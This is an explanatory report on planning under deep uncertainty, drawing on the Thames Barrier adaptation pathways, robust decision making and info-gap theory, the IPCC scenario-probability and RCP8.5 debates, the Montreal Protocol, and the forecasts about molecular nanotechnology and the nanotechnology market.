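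The planners' central estimate was a 90 cm rise in extreme water levels by 2100. Their first worst case was 4.2 metres, which they reduced to 2.7 metres after new modelling. Defences built for 90 cm could prove useless, but building for 4.2 metres could waste billions of pounds.

The planners therefore worked out how much rise each measure could handle and arranged the measures into alternative sequences, or pathways. On one pathway, London raises its smaller defences when the water has risen 20 to 30 cm. At 60 to 70 cm, operators start rotating the barrier's gates beyond their normal position, and at 80 to 90 cm engineers improve the barrier itself. That pathway can handle a rise of about 2.3 metres. A rise of 4.2 metres would require a barrage, a permanent dam with locks for ships. The pathways don't diverge until the water has risen more than 50 cm, so people with very different expectations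 for 2100 could agree on the first few decades of work.

Officials must start each new measure before the old one becomes inadequate, because construction takes time. Suppose a wall is high enough until the water rises another 30 cm, and a replacement takes 15 years to build. If the water rises 4 mm a year, work can begin after 60 years, when the water has risen 24 cm. At 10 mm a year, it must begin after 15 years, when the water has risen 15 cm. At 20 mm a year, it must begin at once. The decision to start therefore depends on how fast the water is rising as well as how high it is. A diagram in *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* marks one decision point for the best estimate of the rate and another that allows for uncertainty about it.

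The Environment Agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level, the condition of the walls and how often the barrier closes. Every five years it checks whether the deadlines should move, though the planned heights of the defences stay the same. Its *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) found that the sea at Southend had risen by about 1.4 mm a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 mm a year since 1990. The table shows how the plan then changed, with dates from that review and the agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*.

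| Step | Deadline in the 2012 plan | Deadline in the 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose how to upgrade or replace the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the upgrade or replacement working | 2070 | 2070 |

The agency also kept every option for the barrier open, because a new economic review had found the options' costs and benefits closer together than before. A planner who had chosen the option that looked best in 2012 might have been wrong.

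The deadlines may still be too late. According to The Greenwich Wire's (2026) summary of a Financial Times report, officials have told ministers that the barrier could need replacing between 2050 and 2060 because its gates are closing more often than planners expected. A new barrier could take 30 years to build and cost at least £20 billion. In that case, a decision in 2040 would be just early enough for a barrier needed by 2070, but ministers would have to decide between 2020 and 2030 to have one working between 2050 and 2060.

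Part of the difficulty is that the planners may have been tracking the wrong measure. They treat an average of 50 closures a year as the limit for keeping the barrier reliable, and they had predicted closures from the height of spring tides. But operators also close the barrier to keep the sea out when heavy rain swells the river. In the winter of 2013–14, they had closed it 43 times by 18 February, and Carbon Brief attributes only five of those closures to the tide. The agency has since said it will consider a method that includes river flow. Any trigger has this weakness, because its designers have to guess in advance which signs will indicate a problem.

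Even a good trigger is useful only if somebody acts on it in time. The Environment Agency owns 12% of the estuary's flood defences, so its plan depends on councils and landowners. The plan also depends on the sea rising slowly, and a technology can change faster. AI scores on FrontierMath rose so quickly that a trigger based on them would have given a regulator little time to write a rule.

### Hidden choices and missing options

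RDM's users avoid stating a probability for each future, but they still decide which futures are plausible enough to include. On the Thames, experts changed their minds and lowered the worst case from 4.2 metres to 2.7 metres, and only the higher figure made a barrage look necessary. The choice of participants matters too. Lempert and colleagues asked RAND experts to stand in for people with different interests and opinions in their study of sustainable development. That is a reasonable way to test a method, but a poor substitute for asking those people.

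Counting the futures in which a strategy passes can also bring probabilities back unnoticed. Suppose the ministry's analysts draw the battery's arrival date evenly from the next 50 years. The battery then arrives within ten years in a fifth of the futures. If they draw the date from the next 20 years, it arrives that early in half of them. A strategy that needs an early battery will pass in many more futures in the second set, and an official who prefers the strategy with the most passes has in effect accepted the analysts' probability of early arrival without seeing it.

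RDM's defenders can answer that the futures are meant to expose weaknesses, and that analysts can repeat the comparison under several sets of probabilities. This is a good answer if analysts do repeat it and publish the results. It is less persuasive when they report that a plan "succeeded in 80% of futures" and leave readers to interpret the figure.

Sometimes no robust strategy exists. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, no fixed strategy did well in every future considered, so Lempert and colleagues turned to strategies that change with events. One was a "safety valve", which Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005), in *Shaping the Future*, describe as a way to ensure emissions fall without the cost becoming too high. That works when officials can adjust a policy year by year, but a mayor who must decide tonight whether to evacuate a city below a volcano does not have that time. Evacuating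 half the city would cause much of the disruption and still leave half the people in danger. A regret table would only confirm what the mayor already knows, that either choice could be terrible. The mayor needs the best available estimate of whether the volcano will erupt.

### The dispute over info-gap theory

Info-gap theory is a rival method that the Israeli engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed. Instead of spreading futures across a wide range, the analyst starts with a best estimate and asks how wrong it could be before a strategy failed to deliver some minimum result. In symbols, the robustness of a strategy *s* is

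robustness(*s*) = the largest α for which benefit(*s*, *u*) ≥ *r* for every *u* within a distance α of the estimate

Here *u* is the uncertain quantity and *r* is the minimum acceptable result. The analyst prefers the strategy with the largest robustness, and can repeat the calculation with other values of *r* to see how much robustness falls as the minimum rises.

The ministry's earlier choice between a gas station, waiting for the battery and importing electricity shows how this works. If *p* is the probability that the battery arrives, the expected benefit is 100 − 300*p* for the gas station and −20 + 320*p* for waiting. Imports are worth 35 whatever the value of *p*. Suppose the ministry needs at least 40, which rules out imports. If its best estimate of *p* is 10%, waiting falls short of 40 at that estimate, while the gas station is acceptable until *p* reaches 20%. The gas station therefore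 has a robustness of 10 percentage points, and the ministry builds it.

With a best estimate of 25%, the recommendation reverses. The gas station is worth only 25, while waiting is worth 60 and is acceptable as long as *p* is at least 18.75%, so waiting now has a robustness of about six points. Both estimates lie within the 3 to 30% range that the ministry's evidence allows, so two analysts could apply the method correctly and recommend different things.

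Moshe Sniedovich, an operations researcher at the University of Melbourne, made this objection repeatedly from the mid-2000s and called info-gap a "voodoo" decision theory. Ben-Haim had presented the method as suited to severe uncertainty, when the best estimate may be little more than a guess. Sniedovich replied that a search outward from a guess examines only values near that guess, and may stop far short of the true value. He also argued that the method was not new, because mathematicians already had the same measure, called the "radius of stability", and because the method was a special case of choosing the option with the best worst case.

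Ben-Haim rejected the last point. He argued that an analyst can't find a worst case without knowing how bad things can get, and info-gap theory sets no upper limit on α. Sniedovich answered that the calculation still takes the worst result at each distance and compares it with a requirement, which makes it a worst-case rule in mathematical form. He seems right about the form, but the method can still be useful even if the rule is old.

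The objection about the starting point is more serious. Info-gap analysis suits an engineer who trusts a measurement of a beam's strength and wants to know how much error the bridge could tolerate, but it makes much less sense when rival models give widely different estimates and the evidence favours none of them. RDM is less vulnerable to this problem because its users sample the whole range, but they then have to decide where the range ends.

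### Planning without a credible model

Both methods require a model that connects actions to results. RAND lists water, energy and coastal protection among the uses of RDM, and engineers understand much of the physical system in all three. For an invention that doesn't exist yet, or a society that may respond to it in unfamiliar ways, there may be no comparable knowledge to build a model from. *Robust policy analysis for complex open systems* acknowledges that methods based on a system model are of limited use in such cases. It recommends exploring many models instead of agreeing on one. That helps if at least some of the models include the right relationships, but not if they all omit the same cause.

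Planners can still do part of the work on paper. In the early 1990s, RAND developed assumption-based planning to help the US Army revise its plans after the Cold War, and robust decision making borrows from it. Planners list the assumptions that must hold for a written plan to succeed and pick out those that could plausibly fail during the plan's lifetime. They then decide how to make those assumptions less likely to fail, what to do if they fail, and which events would warn of it.

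To notice that its small station depended on a single supplier, the ministry needed only an engineer who knew the industry and a meeting at which that engineer could object. Without a simulation model, however, the ministry can't estimate how much harm the bankruptcy would do, or find failures that come from several small changes together. It also can't use a computer to search for cases that its own experts would rather ignore. It ends up with a list of weaknesses, which can justify buying spare units much more easily than banning the battery.

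### Whether the method improves decisions

The best direct evidence comes from a laboratory experiment, *Testing the scenario hypothesis* (2017), in which Gong, Lempert and colleagues asked participants to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery. All participants used a computer tool to explore the same options, but some saw the uncertainty as a set of scenarios and others as a forecast with probabilities. The two groups explored the options in similar ways, but those who saw scenarios were significantly more likely to choose strategies that did well across the whole range of possible futures, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst cases.

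The experiment shows that the way analysts present uncertainty can change what people choose. If the forecast's probabilities are sound, extra attention to the worst case may lead people to give up fish for protection they don't need. That caution is easier to defend when the probabilities are guesses.

Evidence from real projects is weaker. Researchers have surveyed water managers who took part in RDM workshops in Southern California, but this measures their opinion of the method, not the quality of the decisions that followed. A fair test would compare agencies that used RDM with similar agencies that didn't, over several decades. Few such pairs exist, and agencies that can afford a study on the scale of the Thames project probably differ from the others in many ways. Chance events, such as a single storm, could also make a plan look better or worse than it was.

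## How did climate policy proceed without agreed probabilities?

Governments have made climate policy for more than thirty years without agreeing on the probabilities of the futures they want to avoid. Physicists can study how the climate responds to greenhouse gases, but warming by 2100 also depends on how much gas people emit, and therefore on population, prices, inventions and laws over several generations. Forecasting emissions is much like forecasting technology. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research for governments, had to decide how to present future emissions.

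### The dispute over scenario probabilities

In 2000 the IPCC published 40 scenarios for twenty-first-century emissions. Modellers had built them around four storylines, which differed in how globalised the world became and in whether people put economic growth or the environment first. The IPCC gave none of the scenarios a probability. According to its report, the uncertainty from anything the models left out was impossible, in principle, to quantify or reduce.

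The American climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001) that people must assess how likely warming is before they can combat it. He argued that if experts didn't supply probabilities, users of the scenarios would make up their own, with less skill. Two months later, Grubler and Nakicenovic, who had helped develop the scenarios, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001) that researchers should study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which was most likely. They argued that social systems differ fundamentally from natural ones. People will choose much of what happens in the twenty-first century, and there is only one, so nobody can count how often each choice occurs.

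van Vuuren, de Vries and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional probabilistic estimates of 21st century greenhouse gas emissions*, describe how the argument continued. Schneider answered that natural scientists also have to estimate probabilities for systems they can't measure. The other side feared that subjective probabilities would replace honest ignorance with "spuriously constructed expert opinion".

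Without frequencies, forecasters can't calculate a base rate, but a Bayesian can still state the odds they would bet at. A better reason for leaving out the probabilities is that the forecast's readers help determine the outcome by how they respond to it. For example, a minister deciding whether to cut emissions has little use for an estimate of how likely ministers are to do so. Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, left the question in their title open, but they considered this kind of reaction to information largely impossible to predict.

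Users soon proved Schneider right. In July 2001 the climate scientists Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper treated all the scenarios as equally likely so that they could calculate a probability range for warming. Equal weighting still requires a choice about what to count. One of the four storylines had three variants, including one with heavy use of fossil fuels. That variant has a probability of one in six if the three variants and the other three storylines all get equal weight, but one in twelve if the four storylines get equal weight and the variants split theirs equally.

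Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004), in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, added that officials tend to believe the expert probabilities that suit their own values and priorities. They recommended methods such as robust decision making, which start with the available policies rather than with probabilities. Van Vuuren and colleagues compromised by giving probabilities to inputs within each storyline but not to the storylines themselves. It is easier to estimate economic growth after assuming rapid globalisation than to estimate the chance of rapid globalisation. Without climate policy, their projected emissions ranged from 800 to 2,500 billion tonnes of carbon over the century, and readers still had to decide which storyline to believe.

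### Targets in place of forecasts

Governments made climate policy while this argument continued. They had already agreed in the 1992 UN climate convention that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, they set a limit on warming of well below 2°C, agreed to try for 1.5°C, and promised to submit new national pledges every five years.

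To use a temperature limit such as 2°C, officials need to know the chance of staying below it if emissions follow a given path. Unlike the disputed probability, scientists can estimate this one from the physics without predicting what governments will do. Modellers designed one of the latest scenarios to have more than a 66% chance of staying below 2°C.

Governments have agreed on a limit to warming, but that has not been enough to meet it. *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) gives a central estimate of 2.9°C of warming by 2100 under the policies in force in 2025. Agreed probabilities for the scenarios would probably not have brought that estimate much closer to the limit, because governments also disagree about who should pay.

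### How the worst case became the default

The best-known scenario is RCP8.5, which researchers published in 2011 and named after its warming effect in 2100, 8.5 watts per square metre. Annual carbon dioxide emissions triple by then and coal use grows fivefold. Hausfather, Peters and Forster, in *On the death of RCP8.5*, explain that its developers chose it from about the 90th percentile of the available scenarios without climate policy. That made it a high-end case even for a world that did nothing. (The percentile is not a probability either, since it depends on which scenarios modellers had chosen to publish.)

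Many researchers nevertheless presented RCP8.5 as "business as usual", the future to expect without new policies. Hausfather and colleagues partly blame this on poor communication between the energy modellers who wrote the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them.

The mistake matters when someone uses the scenario to justify spending. Suppose a sea wall costs €300 million and would prevent flood damage of €500 million under RCP8.5 but only €100 million under a moderate scenario. A city that treats RCP8.5 as the default will build the wall. If it instead gives RCP8.5 a probability of 5% and the moderate scenario 95%, the expected benefit is €120 million, which is less than the wall costs.

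In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for RCP8.5. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that researchers should stop treating this worst-case scenario as the most likely outcome, because clean energy had become cheaper and coal use had levelled off. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues replied that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had stayed within 1% of RCP8.5. Hausfather and Peters answered that the match depended on land-use emissions, and that fossil fuel emissions were falling below the scenario's. Because the scenarios differ most after 2050, fifteen years of totals couldn't settle the dispute.

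Other defenders said that warming soils and forests might release extra carbon, so lower emissions could still lead to severe warming. They also said that an extreme scenario is useful for testing whether a dam or a crop would survive. The second defence is sound, since an engineer can look for a breaking point without knowing how likely the scenario is, but it doesn't justify calling the scenario business as usual.

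The replacement scenarios appeared in April 2026, and modellers released the detailed emissions data in September. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) judge the highest emissions levels in the old scenarios implausible, given the falling cost of renewable energy, the arrival of climate policy and recent emissions. Their new High scenario is "as high as plausible" and assumes that governments abandon existing policies. Its annual emissions in 2100 are 55 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with 126 billion in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5. Hausfather's central estimates of warming are 3.3°C for High and about 4.7°C for SSP5-8.5.

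The team still gives no probabilities. It calls plausibility a subjective judgement and defines a plausible scenario as one with a non-negligible likelihood. But it warns readers that High is not business as usual and that Medium is not the most likely future. It also expects people to consider the extremes less likely than the middle. This ranks the scenarios without numbers, which is level 3 in the table of Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel. A similar warning on RCP8.5 in 2011 could have prevented much of the misuse. A probability might have been worse than a ranking, because experts could easily have set it too high after global emissions had risen 30% in a decade.

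People drew opposite lessons from the change. President Trump announced that the UN's climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong, although RCP8.5 was never a prediction. Hausfather attributes about 0.7°C of the 1.7°C gap between SSP5-8.5 and the current-policy path to real progress, and the rest to the fact that the old scenario was never likely. Pielke (2026), in *Fool Us Once*, complains that an opinion article co-written by Hausfather called the new scenarios "forecasts", and fears that people will misuse High as they misused RCP8.5. Pielke is right that the scenarios are not forecasts. Severe warming is still a danger, however, because the climate may respond more strongly than the central estimate, and the 5–95% range for warming under High in 2100 is 2.6 to 4.4°C.

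### Confidence and likelihood

The IPCC does use probabilities for findings that depend less on human choices. Its authors choose from fixed phrases with defined ranges.

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | more than 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
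| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors also rate their confidence in a finding on a separate scale, from very low to very high, based on how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. In the 2007 report, each level also had a numerical chance of being correct, from less than 1 in 10 for very low confidence, through about 2, 5 and 8 in 10, to at least 9 in 10 for very high. The IPCC dropped these numbers in 2010, so confidence now describes the support for a finding, while likelihood describes its probability. A range can therefore be "likely" with only medium confidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser similarly advised intelligence analysts to report likelihood and confidence separately.

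Readers often misunderstand the IPCC's likelihood phrases. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked people what probabilities sentences in IPCC reports conveyed, first with 223 volunteers in a 2009 study and later with samples from 24 countries. Readers generally placed the phrases closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Someone who takes "very likely" to mean 70% thinks the finding has a 30% chance of being wrong, when the IPCC meant at most 10%. Answers improved when the researchers printed the numbers beside the phrase, which would be an easy change to make.

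Some journalists and bloggers made a different mistake with the sea-level forecast in the 2013 report. The forecast gave a likely range of 0.52 to 0.98 metres for 2100 under RCP8.5, and they took the top figure as the worst case. The scientists who wrote the chapter had to explain that it was not, because a "likely" range leaves up to a one-in-three chance that the true value lies outside it.

### A storyline for collapsing ice

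The Sixth Assessment, published in 2021, tried to prevent that mistake. It gave likely ranges for sea-level rise by 2100, compared with 1995–2014, of 0.44 to 0.76 metres under a middling scenario and 0.63 to 1.01 metres under SSP5-8.5. These ranges cover only processes rated at medium confidence or higher.

They left out some ways ice sheets might break up. Parts of Antarctica's ice rest on ground below sea level that slopes down towards the interior. If the ice edge retreats into deeper water, thicker ice reaches the sea and flows out faster, which causes more retreat. Tall ice cliffs might also collapse under their own weight once the floating ice in front of them has gone. Nobody has seen this kind of collapse spread through a whole ice sheet, and models give different answers about whether it would.

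The IPCC described this danger as a "low-likelihood, high-impact" storyline in which Antarctic ice shelves break up earlier than expected, both kinds of retreat begin and Greenland melts faster. The IPCC said it could not rule out sea-level rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 and 5 metres by 2150 under SSP5-8.5. It had low confidence in those figures and gave them no probability.

This gives planners a number to use without claiming to know its probability. The owner of a beach car park can plan for the likely range, while the designer of a nuclear power station can check what 2 metres would do, as the Thames planners did with their worst case. But the label "low-likelihood" is misleading, because the IPCC's definition includes outcomes whose probability is poorly known, and a reader can't tell whether it means 0.1% or 10%. That makes it hard to decide how much to pay for protection, and the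 economist Martin Weitzman argued that a tail risk of this kind could dominate the calculation.

The figures may also change quickly. In 2024 Mathieu Morlighem and colleagues modelled Antarctica's Thwaites Glacier and found that runaway cliff collapse was unlikely there this century, even if its floating ice disappeared. The 2-metre figure depends on emissions that Van Vuuren and colleagues now consider implausible. The IPCC's next report, expected in 2028 or 2029 according to Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios*, will use a highest-emissions scenario that is lower than the current one.

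### The Montreal Protocol

The treaty that protects the ozone layer is a clearer example of costly action before the science was complete. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. Ozone high in the atmosphere blocks ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer.

| Date | What scientists knew | What governments did |
|---|---|---|
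| 1974–78 | Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had worked out how chlorine from CFCs could destroy ozone, but nobody had detected a loss | The United States and a few other countries banned most CFC sprays |
| March 1985 | Models disagreed about the size of future losses | The Vienna Convention set up cooperation on research, with no cuts |
| May 1985 | British scientists reported that spring ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40%, for unknown reasons | Talks on controls followed |
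| September 1987 | Rival theories blamed chlorine, the solar cycle or winds for the Antarctic hole | The Montreal Protocol required industrial countries to halve their CFC use by the end of the 1990s |
| 1988 | An expert panel concluded that chlorine was the main cause of the hole and found losses over the northern hemisphere too | Countries ratified the treaty, which took effect in January 1989 |
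| 1990 | A first formal review confirmed that the agreed cuts were too small | In London, the parties agreed to end CFC use by 2000 |
| 1992 | Scientists had found further losses outside Antarctica | In Copenhagen, the parties moved the deadline for industrial countries to 1996 |

Forecasts of ozone loss rose and fell in the years before the Montreal Protocol. For steady CFC emissions, the US National Academy of Sciences put the eventual loss at about 7% in 1976, 16.5% in 1979, 5 to 9% in 1982 and 2 to 4% in 1984, as chemists revised their measurements of the reactions. None of the models behind these estimates had predicted the Antarctic hole. Negotiators chose not to base the treaty on the hole because its cause was unsettled. Aircraft measurements that strongly implicated chlorine became public about two weeks after the signing.

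Governments could agree partly because the scientific uncertainty affected the decision less than it affected the forecast. American government economists had concluded that, despite this uncertainty, the benefit of preventing skin cancer deaths would far exceed the cost of the controls. CFC makers had long argued against regulation, but by 1986 the largest, DuPont, thought it could produce substitutes within about five years if governments created a market for them. The American negotiators wanted cuts of about 95%, while the European Community preferred a cap on production. The compromise was a 50% cut, which limited the losses if the theory that CFCs damage the ozone layer was wrong and gave companies a reason to look for substitutes in case it was right.

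The negotiators also made the treaty easy to tighten. Expert panels have to review the science, technology and economics at least every four years. The parties can then change the cuts for chemicals already on the list, by a two-thirds vote if they can't reach consensus, and the change binds everyone without new ratification. Adding a chemical is harder because it requires each country's consent. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help them pay. Limits on trade with non-members discouraged countries from staying out. The parties agreed in advance when to review the evidence and how to vote on changes, but they set no triggers specifying which finding would lead to which cut.

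By 2022 the parties to the Montreal Protocol had phased out about 99% of the chemicals it listed, and a UN assessment projected that Antarctic ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2066. But people remember the protocol because the warning behind it was right, so this example has the same selection bias as the European Environment Agency's collection of early warnings.

### What a new technology lacks

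Ozone and climate scientists had a tested physical theory of the cause before most of the harm appeared. Chemists could measure in a laboratory how fast chlorine destroys ozone, and physicists could measure how carbon dioxide absorbs heat. Makers of a new battery have comparable knowledge about fires. Forecasters have much less to work with when the harm depends on what people do with a technology, or on how a complicated system behaves in untested situations. For example, no one can calculate from a chatbot's design how often criminals will use it successfully.

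Both fields also had long measurement records. British scientists had been recording ozone at the Antarctic station since the 1950s, which is how they noticed the drop. Continuous measurements of carbon dioxide on Mauna Loa in Hawaii began in 1958, and global temperature records go back to the nineteenth century. A technology not yet on sale has no such record of harm, and AI test scores cannot substitute for one.

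Even climate policy lacks a firm baseline for what would happen without mitigation. Hausfather and colleagues call the path the world would have taken without climate policy unknowable, and the newest scenarios no longer include a world with no climate policy. Climate policy can still proceed because more carbon dioxide means more warming on every baseline, so officials know that cutting emissions will reduce warming. Regulators of a new technology may not know even whether a policy will help or harm. A ban on one product could protect the public or drive users to a more dangerous one.

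The Montreal Protocol also had the advantage of covering a short list of chemicals, made by a small number of companies, with substitutes in development. A general-purpose technology with thousands of uses is harder to list and replace. Regulators could still copy the protocol's scheduled reviews and its simpler vote for tightening a rule, but both depend on someone collecting data between meetings. Without incident reports or tests, an expert panel that met every four years would have little new evidence to consider.

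## What does nanotechnology show about acting on speculation?

Governments began spending heavily on nanotechnology around 2000, when they had neither a tested theory of its dangers nor a record of harm. Nanotechnology is science and engineering on a scale below about 100 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). Two forecasts made it famous. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler predicted machines that would build products molecule by molecule and might endanger life on Earth. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) predicted a market worth $1 trillion by 2015. Nobody had built anything like Drexler's machines, while the NSF was counting products that companies already sold or were developing, so we can learn little about one forecast from evidence about the other.

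### Machines that build atom by atom

Chemists usually mix molecules in a liquid and rely on random collisions to bring the right ones together. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler proposed "assemblers", tiny devices that would hold reactive molecules and push them together at a chosen spot. By repeating this step, assemblers could build an object with every atom in its planned place. In *Nanosystems* (1992), he set out the physics of a desktop factory in which conveyors and mechanical arms would join molecular parts into larger and larger ones.

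Drexler expected such factories to be extremely productive because small arms have less distance to cover. An arm a million times shorter, moving at the same speed, completes a million times as many movements per second. An assembler could also build another assembler, and Drexler imagined one that copies itself in 1,000 seconds. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, one machine would have become more than 68 billion.

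The danger comes from the same doubling. As the science writer Philip Ball explains, Drexler's machines would consist mostly of diamond, a form of carbon, so a runaway replicator could use sugar, wood or people as raw material. This outcome became known as "grey goo". The doubling calculation is correct for a replicator that can find enough energy and carbon, but it is not evidence that anybody can build one.

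Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry at Rice University. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced an exchange of four letters between them. Smalley had argued that an assembler would need many "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction. He thought the fingers would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go of an atom they had picked up.

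Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. An assembler would position whole molecules, and it would not have to control each atom separately because the atoms stay bonded to their neighbours. Enzymes do precise chemistry without fingers, and so do ribosomes, the structures in cells that make proteins.

Smalley agreed about enzymes, but pointed out that they work in water, so a machine with enzyme-like tools could not make anything unstable in water. He added that no living thing makes steel or a silicon crystal. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes or roaming replicators. Mechanical arms would line molecules up for repeated collisions and keep them away from anything else they might react with. In his last letter, Smalley accepted that pushing molecules together would cause reactions, but thought they would usually be the wrong ones. He expected the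 list of reactions that worked reliably to be "very, very short".

Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, since Smalley was attacking a design Drexler had not proposed. Smalley's last objection is harder to dismiss. Drexler supported his view with calculations, but only experiments could show how many reactions would work, and neither man had any. Experience with reactions in liquids is also weak evidence about reactions between molecules on mechanical arms. Both men accepted the same laws of physics, but those laws did not settle who was right.

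They also wanted different policies. Drexler thought the potential for abuse made research urgent for the United States and its allies, and compared failing to develop the technology to unilateral disarmament. Smalley feared that nanotechnology would lose public support because of frightening speculation, and accused Drexler and his circle of having "scared our children".

### What the reviewers advised

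In 2004 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, and the Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed nanotechnology. They found no evidence that anyone would build self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future, and concentrated on the nanoparticles that factories were already making. Their advice on nanoparticles did not depend on the probability of grey goo, the scenario in which self-replicating machines multiply out of control. Because a substance can be more toxic as tiny particles than in bulk, they advised regulators to treat nanoparticles as new chemicals and to require a safety assessment before companies put them in consumer products. They also advised against releasing free nanoparticles to clean up polluted land until research showed that the benefits outweighed the risks.

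Drexler had asked for an independent review of his proposals. In a law of 3 December 2003, two days after the letters appeared, the US Congress ordered a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible. The committee that carried it out decided to consider machines like Drexler's as well, and reported its findings in the National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006).

In self-assembly, molecules arrange themselves without outside direction, as water does when it freezes. The committee found that manufacturers already used self-assembly for materials and simple devices, but it would not work for very complex objects because it has no way to correct errors. If each part has a one-in-a-million chance of going into the wrong place, an object with 1,000 parts comes out perfect 99.9% of the time, but one with 10 million parts comes out perfect about once in 22,000 attempts.

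Drexler's machines were supposed to overcome this problem. To make large objects, they would have to work very fast, with very few errors and almost no wasted energy. The committee accepted that the arguments for them used established science, but nobody had demonstrated many of the key steps. A computer model may show that a structure would be stable without showing how to build it. The committee concluded that how well such systems could eventually perform "cannot be reliably predicted at this time".

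The committee compared Drexler's work to the Russian engineer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 analysis of rockets for space travel, and to studies of space elevators. A rocket put the first satellite into orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, and nobody has built a space elevator. These cases suggest that sound calculations can come decades before a working machine or never lead to one, though two cases are too few to show how often either happens.

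The committee advised funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations and connect them to the theory. This was a way to seek evidence, and it made sense whether Drexler or Smalley was right. Agencies followed the advice on a small scale. In 2008 the US military research agency DARPA and the state of Texas put almost $10 million into a programme led by the company Zyvex Labs, which used a fine tip to remove single hydrogen atoms from silicon. A British research council gave the physicist Philip Moriarty more than £1.5 million to test proposals for building diamond with a similar tip. Moriarty's group learned to flip pairs of silicon atoms by pushing on them, but did not build diamond structures. The US government was spending about $1.5 billion a year on nanotechnology at the time, nearly all of it on other things.

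By 2026 nobody had built an assembler or a nanofactory. Physicists have made small quantum processors by placing individual phosphorus atoms in silicon, and biochemists can design new proteins, the route to molecular machines that Drexler first suggested in 1981. In 2006 the committee calculated that chipmakers would reach atomic dimensions in about 40 years if they kept halving their smallest features every five years. Chip wires were then 90 nanometres wide, so at that rate the narrowest would now be under six nanometres, but they are about ten.

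Twenty years without an assembler is some evidence against the forecast, particularly against versions that predicted assemblers soon. But few people were trying to build one, so the lack of results is much weaker evidence that assemblers are impossible.

### How to count a trillion dollars

The NSF's forecast came from a 2001 report on the effects of nanotechnology on society. NSF officials added up estimates, mostly from industry, of the markets that nanotechnology would affect within 10 to 15 years. The largest were $340 billion for materials, $300 billion for semiconductors, $180 billion for drugs, $100 billion for chemical plants and $70 billion for aerospace. Together these come to $990 billion. The figure for drugs was about half of the industry's expected production.

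In Nanowerk's *Debunking the trillion dollar nanotechnology market size hype*, Michael Berger explains why such totals are so large. The consultancy Cientifica counted the full value of any product that contained nanotechnology. If a drug costs $100 a dose and includes 10 cents' worth of nanomaterial, the whole $100 is counted, a thousand times the value of the nanomaterial. Likewise, a car with nanoparticles in one component counts as a nanotechnology product. The table gives several forecasts, including a lower one from Nanowerk's *Nanotechnology market forecasts* (2010).

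| Source of the forecast | What it counted | Size of the market |
|---|---|---|
| NSF | Markets that nanotechnology would affect | $1 trillion by 2015 |
| Lux Research | Sales of products incorporating nanotechnology | $2.9 trillion by 2014 |
| Cientifica | Whole products, without semiconductors | $1.5 trillion by 2015 |
| Cientifica | Whole products, with semiconductors | $2.95 trillion by 2015 |
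| *Nanotechnology: A Realistic Market Assessment* | Nanomaterials, tools and devices | $26 billion in 2015 |
| Lux Research | Nanomaterials alone | $3.6 billion by 2010 |

The $26 billion estimate consisted of more than $19 billion for materials, $6.8 billion for tools and about $0.2 billion for devices. The NSF's figure is more than 38 times as large, but the two forecasters could have agreed completely about what companies would sell in 2015. They were mostly measuring different things, whereas rival models of a new battery give different probabilities for the same event. A clear definition would have removed much of the forecasters' disagreement.

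IEEE Spectrum's *Sales Figures for Nanomaterials Constitute Just One Economic Metric of Nanotechnology* defends the larger figures, arguing that if a drug can't work without its nanoparticle, none of the drug's value would exist without it. For example, the Pfizer–BioNTech and Moderna Covid vaccines use fatty nanoparticles to carry RNA into cells. The vaccines brought in about $54 billion in 2021, so the price of the fat alone would greatly understate what nanotechnology contributed. But the vaccines also needed the RNA. If the makers of the RNA and the makers of the nanoparticles each claimed the full $54 billion, the total would be twice what buyers paid. It would be better to ask how much value the nanoparticle adds. If a new drug is worth $100 a dose and the best version without nanoparticles is worth $80, the nanoparticles add $20 a dose.

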